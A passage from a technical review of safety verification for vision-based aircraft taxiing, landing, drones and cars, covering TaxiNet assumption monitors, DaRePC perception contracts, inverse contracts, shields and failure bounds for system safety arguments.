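The method needs a model with finitely many states. At its coarsest, the model divides distance into left, centre and right, with boundaries 2.7 metres from the line, and heading into turned left, straight and turned right, with boundaries at 11.7 degrees. TaxiNet can then give nine different estimates, which the controller maps to three commands:

- **Go straight** if the aircraft seems to be centred and straight, or off to one side but turned back towards the line.
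- **Turn right** if it seems to be on the left and not turned right, or centred and turned left.
- **Turn left** in the mirror-image cases.

In the model of the aircraft's movement, an aircraft that is pointing straight and goes straight stays in its interval. If it turns, it moves one interval to that side and points that way. If it then goes straight, it moves another interval in the same direction. If it instead turns back, it straightens without moving sideways. Leaving the last interval, or turning further when already turned, counts as an error.

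Păsăreanu and colleagues first check that the aircraft is safe when every estimate is right, which it is. They then let the estimates take any value, however wrong, and compute the assumption as follows:

1. Combine the controller and the aircraft into one transition system, a graph whose arrows are events such as "the network estimates centred and straight". Mark the error states, and hide all events that the assumption shouldn't mention.
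2. Work backwards from the errors. If the system can go from some state to an error before another estimate arrives, mark that state as an error too, because no estimate could prevent it.
3. Merge states that the remaining visible events can't tell apart. If any state in a merged group is an error, the whole group counts as one.
4. Allow every sequence of events that the controller and aircraft can never produce, since it can do no harm.
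5. Delete the error states. The sequences of events that are still possible make up the assumption.

An assumption-based monitor can follow these sequences while the aircraft moves, and abort as soon as an estimate arrives that the assumption doesn't allow.

### In what sense the assumption is weakest

If the assumption were stricter than necessary, it would be harder to prove that the camera and network satisfy it. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that their assumption is the weakest one, meaning that a vision component satisfies it if and only if the aircraft is safe with that component. It is like the weakest precondition in the earlier sections, but it applies to sequences of estimates instead of single inputs.

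The inferred assumption depends on whether it can refer to the aircraft's true state or only to the network's estimates. If it can refer to both, it can forbid an estimate in only the states where that estimate is dangerous. If it can refer only to estimates, it must forbid any estimate that would be dangerous in any state the aircraft might be in. Suppose a gust could have left the aircraft either on the left and turned left, or on the right and turned right. It must turn right in the first case and left in the second, so no estimate is safe in both. An assumption over estimates alone would then forbid every estimate, even though a good network could handle either case. A monitor usually has to use this stricter version because it has no access to the aircraft's true position.

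In the published model, however, the monitor loses no information when the true state is hidden. The aircraft always starts centred and straight, each estimate leads to one command, and each command leads to one new state, so the past estimates determine the aircraft's exact state. The monitor tracks this state implicitly. At the coarsest grid, it has seven states, one for each combination of position and heading that the aircraft can reach. With n + 1 distance intervals there are 3n + 1 such combinations, which matches the size of every assumption that Păsăreanu and colleagues report.

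### Which wrong estimates are harmless

The version with visible true states can also be broken up into local specifications, which say what the network may report for a single true state. One of them comes from a state that the published output calls Q3. The system reaches Q3 when the aircraft is 2.7 to 8 metres to the right of the line and turned 11.7 to 35 degrees to the right. Going straight would take it off the taxiway, and turning right would take its heading past the limit, so it has to turn left. The controller turns left on only three of the nine estimates:

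- on the right and turned right, which is correct
- centred and turned right, which gets the distance wrong
- on the right and straight, which gets the heading wrong.

The local specification for Q3 requires the estimate to be one of these three. It allows the two wrong estimates, which an ordinary accuracy test would count as failures, because they lead to the same command as the correct one. It excludes "on the right and turned left", which has the correct distance but would send the aircraft straight off the taxiway.

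The table gives the same analysis for every state the aircraft can reach. The last column is calculated from the error frequencies that Păsăreanu and colleagues publish for TaxiNet, assuming, as they do, that errors in distance and heading are independent.

| True position and heading | Safe commands | Safe estimates | Share of TaxiNet's estimates that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| centred, straight | any | 9 of 9 | 0% |
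| centred, turned left | straight, right | 6 of 9 | 0.2% |
| left, straight | straight, right | 6 of 9 | 1.4% |
| left, turned left | right | 3 of 9 | 2.9% |
| centred, turned right | straight, left | 6 of 9 | 10.4% |
| right, straight | straight, left | 6 of 9 | 12.1% |
| right, turned right | left | 3 of 9 | 25.7% |

In the last row, TaxiNet gets both distance and heading right only 31% of the time, but gives a safe estimate 74% of the time. The table also shows that the dangerous errors are mostly on the right. The companion study notes that TaxiNet does better when the aircraft is heading left, and suggests that the camera's position may be the reason. Developers could use this left-right difference, which an overall accuracy figure would not show, to decide which images to collect next.

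Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that a network meeting all the local specifications also satisfies the assumption. The specifications are easier to test because they apply to single labelled images, whereas the assumption applies to sequences. The industrial partner uses the specifications to help work out requirements for the network. The researchers also suggest training networks to meet the specifications instead of to match the true state exactly, but they haven't tried this.

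These specifications are easy to read, but they describe the network's errors, not the situations in which those errors occur. An engineer looking at a wet taxiway at dusk can't tell from the specifications whether TaxiNet will satisfy them there. The next section covers perception contracts, which also limit a network's errors, and a way to connect such limits to light and fog.

### Size, time and the meaning of a finer grid

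Păsăreanu and colleagues repeated the computation with finer distance intervals, keeping three intervals for heading:

| Distance intervals | Possible estimates | States of controller and aircraft | States of the assumption | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 |
| 15 | 45 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 |
| 51 | 153 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 |
| 101 | 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 82 |

The assumption stays small enough to run as a monitor even when the network has hundreds of possible outputs. The time needed to compute it doesn't depend on the network's size, because the computation doesn't involve the network.

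The last row doesn't describe the same aircraft more accurately, though, because refining the grid changes how far the aircraft moves in a step. A turn always moves it by one interval, which is about 5.3 metres sideways with three intervals and would be 16 centimetres with 101 equal intervals. At 5 metres per second, an aircraft turned between 11.7 and 35 degrees takes 2 to 5 seconds to move 5.3 metres sideways, but no more than 0.16 seconds to move 16 centimetres. The finest model would therefore have the aircraft change its heading by about 23 degrees, the width of a heading interval, in a fraction of a second. The experiment is good evidence that the algorithm scales, but it doesn't provide a usable assumption at that resolution.

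### How soon the network breaks the assumption

Păsăreanu and colleagues also estimated how often their monitor would intervene, since one that aborts every few seconds would be safe but useless. They replaced the camera and network with a table of error frequencies from the 11,108 images. For example, when the aircraft is turned right, TaxiNet classifies 51.6% of the images correctly, 37.7% as "straight" and 10.7% as "turned left". They then used PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, to compute the chance that a run breaks the assumption and to confirm that the aircraft never violates either safety requirement while the monitor is active.

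The chance of breaking the assumption tends to 1 as the run gets longer, but it grows much more slowly for the more accurate of two networks. This rate is more informative than the limit, since any persistent risk eventually leads to the same limit. The published frequencies for one network imply that about half of runs break the assumption within ten steps and about three-quarters within twenty, with a long-run risk of about 7% per step.

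This figure depends heavily on the grid. The companion study uses the same images with five distance intervals, and its frequencies imply a long-run risk of only about 2% per step. This is probably mainly because a single wrong turn takes the aircraft from the centre to the outermost interval when there are three intervals, but not when there are five. Neither model specifies how long a step lasts, so we can't convert either figure into a risk per minute or per kilometre.

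The companion study also tried to reduce the risk by using rules from Prophecy's tree-learning method to flag images on which TaxiNet is likely to be wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. About 82% of the images passed, and on those, accuracy rose from 62% to 66% for distance and from 70% to 76% for heading. When an image fails, the system takes another, and it aborts after ten failures in a row. Aborting was very unlikely in the PRISM analysis, but the model gives every new image the same 82% chance of passing, so the probability of ten failures in a row is only 3 in 100 million. Images taken moments apart on a dark taxiway look much alike, so one failure makes the next more likely, and the true probability could be far higher.

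More generally, these analyses assume that the mix of images stays the same throughout a run. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, dropped this assumption by splitting the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly for 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. They then computed the chance of an error over two periods of 20 steps each, for an aircraft with at least a 90% chance of starting centred and straight:

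| Light in the two periods | Highest chance of an error |
|---|---|
| bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| all images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and much too low for a dark one. Even the 3% may come partly from the small share of runs that start in a bad position.

Watson and colleagues also compute a weakest precondition, this time over the aircraft's starting state. Let $x_i$ be the probability that it starts in state $i$, and $b_i$ the chance of an error from there. The total chance of an error is then $x \cdot b$, and the weakest precondition for keeping it at or below a limit ε is

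$$x \cdot b \le \varepsilon$$

In the paper's small example, the chance of an error is 0.2 from one state and 0.1 from the other. To keep the overall chance of an error at or below 0.15, the aircraft must have at most a 50% chance of starting in the riskier state. The paper states that 70% is also acceptable, but this would give 0.17. The condition is exact and easy to compute, but it takes the error frequencies as given.

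### What the discrete model omits

The model has no wind or slipping tyres, and the aircraft's starting position is known exactly, so a network that ignores its camera and always reports "centred and straight" satisfies the weakest assumption. The controller then always steers straight, and the model aircraft never leaves the line. On a real taxiway, small disturbances would add up until the aircraft left the taxiway, and the monitor would not raise an alarm. The theorem still holds, since it claims only that the assumption is weakest for the given model. But a proof that some network satisfies this assumption would be poor evidence that the real aircraft is safe.

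The model also rules out some ordinary situations. The aircraft can never be on the left and turned right, because turning right from there also moves it to the centre, so there is no local specification for an aircraft returning to the line. The model treats all positions within an interval alike, although an aircraft 7.9 metres out and turned outwards may leave the taxiway before a correct command takes effect.

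Later work removes some of these simplifications, usually by accepting a weaker guarantee or a less general condition. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, model taxiing in continuous time at 5 metres per second. They fix a limit on the errors in distance and heading, then compute all the states from which errors within that limit could cause a failure. A network that always reports "centred" would break the limit once the aircraft drifted far enough. But the engineer must choose the limit in advance, so the method doesn't find the most permissive condition. *GUARDIAN* (2026) adds disturbances to the aircraft's movement and overrides the controller when necessary. In one of its simulations, slightly altered images make an unprotected aircraft violate its safety limits.

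*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) keeps the discrete grid but adds a small chance that wind or a faulty actuator turns "go straight" into a turn. The network outputs a set of possible states, which the researchers size using test images so that it contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A shield, a program that blocks unsafe commands, then allows only commands that are safe for every state in the set. In simulations with a small wheeled robot, larger sets led to fewer failures but more often left no permitted command. The researchers leave a guarantee for whole runs to future work, partly because the shield changes where the robot goes and therefore which images the network receives.

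In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) instead track how likely each true state is, given all the estimates so far. They use ranges for TaxiNet's error frequencies to allow for the limited data. When they set their most cautious shield to minimise failures, 25.5% of 20-step runs failed and another 21.5% got stuck with no permitted command. In this model, a shield with access to the true state could always choose a safe command, so uncertainty about the state accounts for all of these failures. Even at the strictest setting they tested, the formal guarantee is only a $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, chance of staying safe for 20 steps.

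They also tried an earlier shield that considers only which errors are possible, not how likely they are. With this shield, no state of knowledge guaranteed safety for TaxiNet, so it blocked almost every run from the start. As in the gust example, once the estimates no longer reveal the true state, requiring certainty can rule out everything, and the probability of each error starts to matter.

### The half of the proof that is missing

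Păsăreanu and colleagues don't prove that the camera and TaxiNet satisfy the assumption. Their error frequencies suggest that they don't, since about a quarter of TaxiNet's estimates are unsafe in the worst state. The monitor aborts the run when such an error occurs. Whether aborting is safe depends on what the aircraft does next, such as braking or handing over to a pilot, which the model doesn't include.

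Proving the missing half requires a mathematical description of the images the camera can produce. To get one, some researchers train an image generator that takes the aircraft's state and a few extra numbers and draws an image the camera might take. Joining the generator to the vision network forms a single network with very few inputs, which is much easier to verify. The taxiing benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe has four inputs, two for the aircraft's state and two for the variation between images. But it checks only whether the controller's output stays close to a simple linear formula, not whether the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

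A generator's extra inputs usually have no physical meaning, so a proof over a range of them doesn't identify the conditions it covers. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, train a generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting. A box of inputs then corresponds to a range of conditions that people can understand. On taxiing and emergency braking, the generator reproduced new images more faithfully than earlier ones with up to 130 times as many parameters. The researchers ran verification only on emergency braking. With colour images, they settled more than 80% of the states by proof or by finding a failure.

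As Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge, such a proof applies to the real system only as far as the generator reproduces real images faithfully. The generator could miss a reflection or a patch of worn paint that never appeared in its training images. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) uses data from a new environment to test statistically whether the model behind a proof is still valid there, and weakens the safety guarantee if it probably isn't.

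## Finding the light and fog conditions under which vision-based flight is safe

Because Păsăreanu and colleagues left the vision network out of their analysis, their assumption doesn't cover light or weather. A perception contract adds data about the network, so a program can search for the conditions in which flight is safe. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes such a program, DaRePC, and applies it to a landing aircraft and a racing drone. In simulation, all 50 flights under the conditions it found were safe, while 27 of 30 flights under other conditions were unsafe. This is good evidence that the program finds roughly the right conditions. But the safety proof holds only if the vision component meets its contract on every image, and it failed to on some images.

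### Conformance and correctness

A perception contract maps each true state of the aircraft to a set of estimates that the vision component may return in that state. It must satisfy two conditions, conformance and correctness. Conformance requires every actual estimate to fall inside the set, for all the states and environments the contract covers. Correctness requires the aircraft to stay safe even if the vision component returns the worst estimate in the set at every step. If both hold, the aircraft is safe with its real vision component.

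The two conditions conflict because a contract narrow enough to be safe excludes many of the estimates that the component produces, while a wider one allows dangerous errors. Conformance is rarely complete in practice, so Li and colleagues measure it as the share of observations that fall inside the contract.

The approach began with lane keeping in cars. *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022) argued that fully formal verification of perception would probably remain difficult, and instead built approximations of perception from data and safety requirements. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "perception contract". Both papers used a fixed range of environments, whereas DaRePC shrinks the range until the system is safe.

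For example, suppose an aircraft is to one side of a line, and at each step it moves back by half of its estimated offset. At fog level e, which ranges from 0 to 1, the estimate can be wrong by up to 10e metres. If the aircraft is at most b metres from the line now, it will be at most 0.5b + 5e metres away after the next step. The aircraft starts within 2 metres of the line and must stay within 4.

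In the thickest fog, the limit after one step is 6 metres, so the contract isn't correct. If we exclude fog above 0.4, the limit rises from 2 metres to 3, then 3.5, then 3.75, and never passes 4. The environmental assumption is therefore "fog is at most 0.4".

This limit is cautious because it assumes that every error is as large as possible and pushes the aircraft in the same direction. If the errors were independent and spread evenly between −4 and 4 metres, the aircraft's offset would have a standard deviation of only about 1.3 metres.

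### How DaRePC searches

DaRePC has no formula for the errors, so it learns them from simulated images:

1. Draw random combinations of a state and an environment, and record the vision component's estimate for each.
2. Fit a function that predicts the estimate from the true state. This gives the centre of the contract and accounts for any consistent bias.
3. Fit a second function, the radius, so that a chosen share of the estimates lie within that distance of the centre.
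4. Take a set of starting states, and compute all the states that the aircraft could reach if the estimates can be anything in the contract.
5. If all of these are safe, approve the starting states. If at some moment all of them are unsafe, stop and return a counterexample.
6. If only some are unsafe, split the starting states in two, remove environments in which the estimates are far from the truth, and refit the contract. Continue until every set of starting states has approval.

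Step 3 uses quantile regression to place 91% of the estimates inside the contract. The loss is 0.91 for each unit by which an error exceeds the radius and 0.09 for each unit by which the radius exceeds an error. The radius that minimizes the total loss leaves about 9% of the estimates outside.

Li and colleagues prove that the search always ends with a contract or a counterexample, provided that the contract closes in on the component's actual output as the environments shrink towards a single one. They also prove that a returned contract is correct. (The published loop doesn't recheck starting states that it approved before refitting the contract, so this proof also needs each new contract to lie inside the previous one. That was true of the three contracts they compare.)

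The number of samples comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over independent samples is likely to be from the true average. For the actual conformance to be at most ε below the measured one, except with probability δ, the program needs

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

samples. For the landing aircraft, Li and colleagues wanted 90% conformance, a gap of 1% and a failure probability of 0.1%. This gives n = 6.908/0.0002, or about 34,500. They used 40,000, and set the radius to contain at least 91% of them.

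### Landing in different light

The simulated aircraft approaches a runway from 2.3 kilometres away, descending at 3 degrees from a height of 120 metres. A neural network finds key points on the runway in each camera image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must abandon the approach if it leaves a sequence of boxes that shrink towards the touchdown point.

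Two numbers describe the environment: the intensity of the ambient light, from 0.2 to 1.2, and the angle of the sun relative to the runway, from −0.1 to 0.6 radians. The search begins with all combinations of these and shrinks this set towards a nominal environment with an intensity of 1.0 and an angle of 0.

After 12 refinements, DaRePC found a set of environments for which the contract is correct, with a measured conformance of 92.4%. It removed most environments with an intensity below 0.6 or above 1.15, but the set has two interesting exceptions. Both occur when the sun is at 0.25 to 0.4 radians (14 to 23 degrees):

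- At an intensity of 0.95 to 1.1, close to the nominal light, the glare makes the runway too bright for the network to find the key points.
- At an intensity of 0.4 to 0.6, which is normally too dark, the sun adds enough light for the network to work reliably.

The same sun position therefore makes flight unsafe in good light but safe in dim light. Separate ranges for light and sun position couldn't express this, and an engineer who tested one factor at a time would probably miss it. The set isn't convex, but it is easy to read because it fits on a two-dimensional plot with familiar axes. These conditions are also much easier to monitor in flight than a network's error, because a sensor can measure the light, and the time and place determine the sun's position.

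The result also depends on where the aircraft starts. It covers starting positions within a box 10 metres long, 10 metres wide and 4 metres high. When Li and colleagues enlarged the box to 30 metres long and 40 metres high, DaRePC returned a counterexample instead. All 30 simulated landings from the states and environments in the counterexample violated the requirement.

### Flying a drone through fog

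In the other case, a drone has to pass through a sequence of gates. The environment varies in fog, from none to heavy, and in ambient light, from bright to dark. The vision component is a particle filter, which keeps many guesses about the drone's position, moves them forward with a model of the drone, and gives more weight to those that match the latest image.

The drone's position estimates were much less reliable, so Li and colleagues required only 70% conformance. DaRePC needed 23 refinements to find a roughly round set of environments near clear, bright conditions.

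| | Landing | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Required conformance | 90% | 70% |
| Gap and failure probability | 1%, 0.1% | 2%, 1% |
| Samples required | 34,539 | 5,757 |
| Refinements | 12 | 23 |
| Conformance on the fitted data | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance during test runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe runs inside the found set | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Of these, runs that stayed within the computed reachable states | 29 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
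| Unsafe runs outside the found set | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The difference between runs inside and outside the found sets is far too large to be chance. The runs outside also give a rough idea of coverage, since a safe run there comes from an environment that DaRePC may have removed unnecessarily. Two of the ten landings outside the sets were safe, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of safe landings in the removed environments is 3% to 56%.

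A particle filter also fits the definition of a contract poorly. Under the definition, the estimate depends only on the current state and environment, but the filter's estimate also depends on earlier images. Li and colleagues therefore sampled along the drone's planned path, so the measured conformance may not hold for a drone that reaches the same position by another route.

### What the safety proof requires

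The proof that the real system is safe requires every observation to fall within the contract. During the 30 test landings, 410 of about 30,000 observations fell outside it, an average of about 14 per landing. Unless these were concentrated in a few landings, the proof doesn't apply to a typical landing. In one landing, the aircraft left the set of states that DaRePC computed as reachable, although it stayed within the safety requirement.

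The landings were probably safe because the proof is conservative. In the example with fog, a single error of 5 metres breaks the contract but moves an aircraft on the line by only 2.5 metres. An error of 12 metres would move it by 6 metres and violate the requirement. Both errors count as one miss when conformance is measured. Using a contract with exceptions would also require knowing how large the misses are and whether they occur in a row.

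The test runs are therefore the most direct evidence of safety, and there are few of them. A system with a true failure rate of 9.5% would still have a 5% chance of landing safely 30 times in a row, so the results show only that the failure rate is below about 10% at 95% confidence, or 14% for the drone's 20 runs. Showing that fewer than one landing in a thousand fails would take about 3,000 safe runs.

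More samples could bring conformance closer to the level the proof requires. Suppose an engineer wants at most a 1% chance that any of the 1,000 observations in a landing falls outside the contract. A miss rate of one in 100,000 would be enough. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 independent observations without a miss, which is feasible in simulation. The harder problem is that the contract would have to be wider, and it might then be correct only for a much smaller set of environments, or for none.

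Conformance is also an average over all the environments in the set, but each landing takes place in only one of them. An average of 92.4% could mean 95% in most of the set and 43% in the remaining twentieth. Li and colleagues do show conformance separately for each part of the landing set, which helps. A requirement for the worst part would be more useful than one for the average, because averaging can obscure differences between conditions, as it did when pooling bright and dark images gave a misleading risk for TaxiNet.

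### Fitting and testing on the same data

The sampling formula assumes that the contract was fixed before anyone drew the samples. DaRePC fits the contract to the samples and then measures conformance on the same samples. Quantile regression places at least 91% of them inside the contract, so the measurement can't fail, even if conformance on new images is low. In the extreme case, a very flexible centre function could pass through every sample with a radius of zero. Measured conformance would then be 100%, while conformance on new images could be close to zero.

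Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, add a term for this. They study contracts that run in the other direction, from the estimate to the truth, but the statistical problem is the same. Except with probability $2e^{-2N\epsilon^2}$, their limit on the share of misses is

$$\text{training loss} + \frac{12L}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{p}{N}} + \epsilon$$

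Here p is the number of adjustable parameters, N is the number of samples, L limits how quickly the contract changes with its parameters, and α is a setting of the loss function. The important part is the square root, which is 0.035 for a simple contract with 50 parameters and 40,000 samples, so overfitting might be minor in that case. DaRePC's formula has no such term.

The corrected limit can be useless for large networks. Sun and colleagues trained a network with roughly 11,000 parameters and had 5,000 samples. The middle term is then about 18 times L/α, so the limit exceeds 100% unless L/α is below about 0.06.

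DaRePC also uses data to decide which environments to remove. An environment in which the vision component did well by luck is more likely to stay, so the remaining set looks better than it is. In a closer examination of this process, Li and colleagues started with 80,000 samples and discarded those from the removed environments, which left 62,638 after six refinements. Measured conformance rose from 85.9% to 89.1%. Much of this increase is probably real, since DaRePC removes environments in which the component does badly, but we can't measure how much with the same samples used to choose the environments.

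As with RF-ProVe's boxes, the solution is to test on fresh samples. If the engineer draws another 34,500 from the final set of environments and counts the misses, the original formula is valid, however many times the program refitted the contract. The test landings are a partial substitute, and their 98.6% suggests that overfitting wasn't severe. But 30,000 observations from 30 landings carry much less information than 30,000 independent ones, because observations within a landing are closely related.

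### Simulated images and new conditions

Li and colleagues ran the actual vision code on simulated images. For the drone, they built the simulator from neural radiance fields, networks that learn a three-dimensional scene from photographs and can render it from new viewpoints. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* calls the soundness of such scene models an open question. If the simulated glare is weaker than real glare, the map of safe light conditions will also understate the effect of glare.

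The numbers on the map are also simulator settings, so someone has to work out, for example, what reading on a real light sensor corresponds to an ambient light of 0.6. Factors that don't appear on the map, such as a wet runway or a dirty lens, have only their simulated values. Li and colleagues also studied fog and rain for the landing aircraft, but they don't give the results.

Even with perfect images, the sampling formula applies only if real flights produce the same mix of states and environments as the samples. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest detecting such shifts as future work. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* notes that no study of perception contracts had examined a change in the images. Its own check for new environments, which works on a related kind of model, estimates for each state how likely it is that the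 errors still fit that model. In a simulated navigation task, the median confidence across states was 65–78% in four unchanged environments and 0% in ten changed ones. Because these are medians, nearly half of the states could have a much lower confidence. The separation is clear, but the changes were severe enough to cut the success rate from 100% to 50% or less. The researchers left out milder changes because they couldn't tell whether the model still applied.

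*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a successor to DaRePC, uses Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying brightness and snow. Its program uses a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the aircraft is from its planned path, instead of computing reachable states. For every state outside a target region, the program checks that this measure falls whichever estimate in the contract the aircraft receives. If it does, the aircraft always returns to within 3.6 metres of the path. The aircraft no longer has to start from a small box of states, and the program again found environments for which it could prove the property. But the proof still assumes full conformance, and the program fits its contracts with the same sampling formula as DaRePC.

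### Contracts that run from the estimate to the truth

An ordinary perception contract is hard to use during flight because looking up the allowed estimates requires the true state. An inverse perception contract takes the estimate and any other information the system has about itself, and returns a set that should contain the true state.

Sun and colleagues tested this on a real quadcopter that had to land on a pad it could locate only through its camera. Most of the error came from a delay between the camera and the system that tracked the quadcopter. They trained a network to return an ellipsoid around the pad's likely position, with a penalty for large ellipsoids. If the ellipsoid fitted into a box of 10 × 10 × 5 centimetres, the quadcopter landed. Otherwise it flew closer and measured again.

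The quadcopter landed safely in all ten runs. When the researchers replaced the learned ellipsoid with a tiny one, which made the quadcopter rely on its first measurement, it failed in nine of ten. These failures show that the first measurement was often poor, but the tiny ellipsoid is a weak baseline because a quadcopter that always flew closer and measured twice might have done just as well without a contract.

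The ellipsoid missed the true position in 0.19% of measurements when the camera's buffer held one image, as in training. With larger buffers, and so longer delays, misses rose to 0.93%, 2.05%, 4.07% and finally 11.05% with five images. A single software setting can therefore make a contract almost 60 times less reliable. (Sun and colleagues report about 300 measurements per test, but 0.19% of 300 is less than one. One miss in about 525 would give this figure, so that test was probably larger.)

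Unlike ordinary contracts, inverse contracts are also sensitive to changes in how often the system visits each state, because the same estimate can come from several states. A new controller could change their miss rate by flying a different route, even if the camera and the light stayed the same.

A single ellipsoid describes some obstacles poorly, such as an L-shaped sofa. In *Gaussian Mixture-Based Inverse Perception Contract for Uncertainty-Aware Robot Navigation*, Du, Kim and Lyu (2026) combine up to seven. They also treat each trial as one sample, so related observations aren't counted as independent, and include a term for the contract's complexity. Their guarantee still has a gap, because it assumes the training loss is at least as large as the miss rate. A point just outside a single ellipsoid counts as 1 miss but can add only 0.69 to the loss.

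In simulated rooms with two obstacles, the ellipsoids contained at least 99.5% of the obstacle points on average. The robot still failed in 6 of 50 trials with a sofa and a chair, and in 5 of 50 with two sofas, by colliding or running out of time. With one ellipsoid per obstacle, it failed in 15 and 7 trials, respectively. The two-trial improvement with two sofas could easily be chance.

### Acting on the riskiest possible state

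Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use the same idea to correct a car's perception while it drives. Given an estimate y, they consider the preimage of y under the contract M, which is the set of all true states that could have produced it:

$$M^{-1}(y) = \{x : y \in M(x)\}$$

The car then acts as if it were in the riskiest of these states from which it can still stay safe. For example, if the car ahead could be between 15 and 25 metres away, the controller uses 15 metres. To get the range of possible states for each estimate, the researchers train a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random, and run it repeatedly, rather than calculating the range from a contract.

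The tests covered 54 combinations of three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering methods in a driving simulator. The car had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. With perfect perception, it was safe in all 54 combinations. With the real vision networks, it was safe in the nine with clear skies but unsafe in all 45 with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe. The car took on average only 2.8% longer to finish than with perfect perception, so it didn't become safe just by stopping.

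Miao and colleagues prove that the correction always works if conformance is complete. On test data, it was 91.2%. They found misses in the logs of all 12 remaining failures and conclude that these caused them. But with 9% of observations outside the contract, the successful runs probably had misses too. Success also varied a great deal with the steering method:

| Steering method | Unsafe without correction | Safe with correction |
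|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit, which aims at a point ahead | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley, which uses heading and distance from the lane centre | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic steering | 15 | 15 |

All three methods used the same vision networks and learned contract, so misses can't be the whole explanation. Some steering methods must tolerate misses better than others, or lead the car into states where misses are less common.

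The proof also requires that any action that keeps a riskier state safe keeps every less risky state safe, and steering seems to violate this. The condition makes sense for the distance to the car ahead, since braking hard enough for a gap of 15 metres is also enough for 25. But the risk of leaving the lane grows with distance from the centre on either side. If the car could be far to the left or slightly less far to the right, the rule uses the left position, which is riskier, and steers right. If the car is actually on the right, this takes it out of the lane. The aircraft in the gust example had the same problem, and no choice of a single "riskiest" state can solve it.

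## Using an inferred condition in a system safety argument

A safety argument for a whole system must establish a claim such as "fewer than one landing in 10,000 leaves the runway". An inferred condition can help establish that claim, but engineers also need to know how often the condition is true in operation and what happens when it is false. The assume-guarantee rule avoids both questions by requiring the condition to hold every time. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider this infeasible to prove for a camera and a vision network, so they estimate how often TaxiNet violates the condition.

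### The failure bound

Let F mean that a landing fails, and C that the condition is true throughout the landing. Each failure occurs either with C true or with C false, so

$$P(F) = P(F \text{ and } C) + P(F \text{ and not } C) \le P(F \text{ and } C) + P(\text{not } C)$$

The chance of failure is therefore at most the chance that the condition is false plus the chance of a failure while it is true. The bound is pessimistic because it counts every landing where the condition is false as a failure, but it needs no assumption about how failures and the condition are related.

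A proof of soundness can reduce P(F and C) to zero, provided that the verifier and the model of the aircraft are right. It has no effect on P(not C). Some invented numbers show how much this matters:

| Landings on which the condition is true | Failure rate while it is true | Most failures per 10,000 landings, with no other evidence | The same, if at most 1% of the other landings fail |
|---|---|---|---|
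| 1% | 0 (proved) | 9,900 | 99 |
| 28% | 0 (proved) | 7,200 | 72 |
| 99% | 0 (proved) | 100 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 10,000 (tested) | 11 | 1.1 |

The last row has no proof, but its limit in the third column is 900 times lower than that of the first row, which has a perfect proof. The fourth column adds separate evidence, such as flight tests, about landings outside the condition. If those tests showed a failure rate of at most 1% for all landings, the limit would be 100 failures without an inferred condition and 99 with the perfect proof, because its condition is rare. The second row resembles the largest ACAS Xu pattern, which held on 28% of the data. Even if that pattern had been sound and the data had reflected real encounters, most encounters would have needed other evidence.

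A monitor can improve on these limits by handing control to a pilot whenever the condition is false. The risk outside the condition is then the risk of the handover, which may be small. But in the first row, the pilot would have to take over for 99 out of every 100 landings.

To use the bound, an engineer needs a proof about the network and a postcondition that matters to the system. For example, a proof that a network advises "clear of conflict" limits the number of collisions only if that advice is safe in the situations concerned. The condition also has to cover a whole landing, while most inferred conditions apply to a single input. If a condition holds for 99.9% of images and a landing uses 1,000 independent images, it holds throughout only 37% of landings. Real images from one landing resemble each other, so the images that don't meet the condition would probably cluster in fewer landings.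 The percentage would then be higher, but someone has to measure it per landing. Someone must also be able to tell whether the condition holds, before a flight or early enough during it to do something else.

### Narrow and circular conditions

A sound condition C may be so narrow that it is almost never true, which makes P(not C) close to 1. Searches tend to produce such conditions because adding a constraint to a sound condition keeps it sound. In the extreme case, no input satisfies the condition and the proof is trivially valid, as with the on/off patterns for $y_1 > 1$ in the four-neuron network.

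Engineers can look for this fault by counting how many recorded flights satisfy the condition. If none of 3,000 independent flights satisfies it, the condition is true on at most about 0.1% of flights, at 95% confidence. Repeating the count for each kind of weather helps because a condition could be true on 99% of an airline's landings over a year but on none of its landings in snow, and the yearly figure would then be no use for an airport where it often snows.

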